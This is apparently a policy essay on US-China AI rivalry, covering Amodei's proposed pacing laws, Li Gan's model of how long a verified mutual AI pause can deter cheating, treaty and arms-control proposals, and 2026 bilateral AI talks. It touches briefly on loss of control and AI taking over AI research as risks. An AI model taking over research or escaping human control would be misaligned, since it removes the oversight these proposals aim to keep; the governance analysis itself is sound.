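Amodei wants a year or two, but the measured lead is about three months. A leader that stops can stay ahead for longer than its measured lead, because the follower has less and less left to copy. On the assumptions discussed below, a three-month lead would last about six months if copying supplied four-fifths of the follower's initial progress, and about four months if it supplied half. Both are well short of a year, so the rest of the time would have to come from an agreement with China or from a larger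 lead.

In a paper on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argues for a larger American lead in AI. It urges Washington to "lock in" the country's advantage by tightening controls on chips, stopping Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models, and spreading AI faster through democracies. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also benefit commercially from these measures.

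But Bauschard warns that the prospect of an overwhelming American lead could push China to act while it still can, and cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics that suggested Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became durable. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo likewise argues that aggressive American policy risks causing a conflict and undermining progress towards global rules on AI safety. Amodei can fairly reply that a lead used to slow down threatens China less than one used to race ahead. But Beijing would have to believe that the lead was meant for slowing down, and his company is asking Washington to make it permanent.

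In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected in November stopping or pausing AI altogether as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes laws that would require companies to assess risks, accept tests and audits, and admit outside evaluators. The laws would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over AI research completely, and pace the most advanced models more generally. Amodei still wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

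These laws would restrain companies more than armies. They would limit how capable the best model may become, but not how many copies of it an armed force runs or how many drones it buys. A government could therefore keep to the permitted pace and still expand its military computing without limit. That would weaken the arrangement, because extra compute makes it easier to exceed the capability limit later.

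### Limits that a rival can check

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, models a pause in which two countries agree to stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If one country secretly keeps improving its AI, the other has to discover this and restart its own programme before it loses its position.

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its initial progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, the follower closes the gap quickly at first, then slows as it runs out of things to copy and has to rely on its own research. Catching up takes 12 months because copying fades gradually, compared with roughly 30 months if the follower had to rely on its own research from the start.

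During the pause, both countries keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every year. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheated could close it. Catching up would take 8.6 months after one year of perfect compliance and 5.7 months after two.

This raises the amount of monitoring that the agreement needs. In the example, a country gets 2.5 by complying, 3.2 by cheating without a response in time, and 1 if the other side catches it and both go back to racing. If q is the chance of catching a cheat in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

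q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

so q has to be at least 32 per cent. Inspectors with 12 months can reach that figure even if they take 31 months on average to find a violation. As the time available shrinks, they have to work faster, which costs more. Eventually monitoring would cost the countries more than the agreement is worth to them.

| Months since the pause began | Time a cheat needs to catch up | Slowest average detection that still deters | Worth the cost? |
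|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 18 months | Just |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

Voluntary cooperation can therefore last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to month 31.8, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. Verified safety research by both sides extends the limit to month 25.5, because it makes the agreement more valuable. For comparison, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause.

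Gan finds that if the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Equal compute therefore makes this kind of agreement harder to keep than unequal compute. A ceiling on compute would help because the time available would stop shrinking if neither country's compute grew.

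These dates should not be taken as forecasts, because Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and takes several other inputs from the AI Futures Project's own judgments. The model also assumes a temporary lead is decisive. In the main example, a cheating follower that passed the frozen leader would still lose the race to the most advanced AI after the leader restarted, so cheating would be less tempting if only the final result mattered.

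Two other assumptions make the model look more reassuring than it is. The first is that monitoring only has to make cheating unprofitable on average, so the minimum needed to deter it would still miss 68 per cent of attempts. Cutting the share missed to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than the countries in the example would pay for. The second is that Gan counts the money inspections cost but not the secrets they might reveal.

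*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The paper acknowledges that the treaty would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections, but it argues that racing would be worse. The risk of leaks may be the largest of these obstacles. Someone less worried about loss of control could accept every fact in the paper and still reject the treaty.

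In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest a narrower aim. They argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly because its military and civilian uses are so similar that inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that the leading states and companies form a kind of cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by using different hardware or marks that others can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets.

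This would make a limit on military computing possible by giving inspectors something to count. It would work best for equipment that the armed forces run themselves, and less well for civilian data centres, which hold most of the chips and which an army could take over in a crisis.

In Gan's simulations, almost the whole benefit of a pause depends on what the two countries do after it. The chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. A 24-month pause by both reduces it to 7 per cent if the danger ends as soon as one of them finishes its AI, but only to 79 per cent if the other then carries on and finishes its own.

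### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, though so far more about accidents and procedures than about limits. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and officials from both countries took it up at trade consultations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the September exchanges as candid and constructive. During Xi's subsequent state visit to the United States, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

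The official US and Chinese statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, but the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue". The difference comes from Trump's dislike of the word "AI" and doesn't mean that Washington wants to discuss only superintelligence. It could still cause confusion if the two governments ever had to agree on which systems a rule covered.

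The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed three goals for the next round of talks: shared definitions of serious risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a larger role for China and other countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described similar plans before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents.

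Such a channel could prevent an accidental war. In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, for example, a quick message from Beijing might have helped players work out who was behind the cyberattack. But a government that was cheating on an agreement would not report itself, so the channel can't replace the inspections in Gan's model. IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI that automates AI research. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling on the American government to build the capacity to pace such research through international coordination.

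After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Xi and President Biden's 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the agreement does not limit how much military computing either country may build, or define how much checking counts as involvement, so an officer who approves a target every few seconds could count as involved.

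*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two countries had not resolved their disputes over AI chips and export controls, despite the warmth between their leaders. The new American restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the leaders met, and analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that such curbs could test the improvement in relations. Washington is asking Beijing to cooperate on the dangers of AI while restricting its access to the chips it needs to build AI. The two policies can coexist, and in Gan's model a gap in compute even makes an agreement easier to enforce. But a Chinese government that expects the restrictions to keep tightening has less reason to accept a pause that would keep it in second place.
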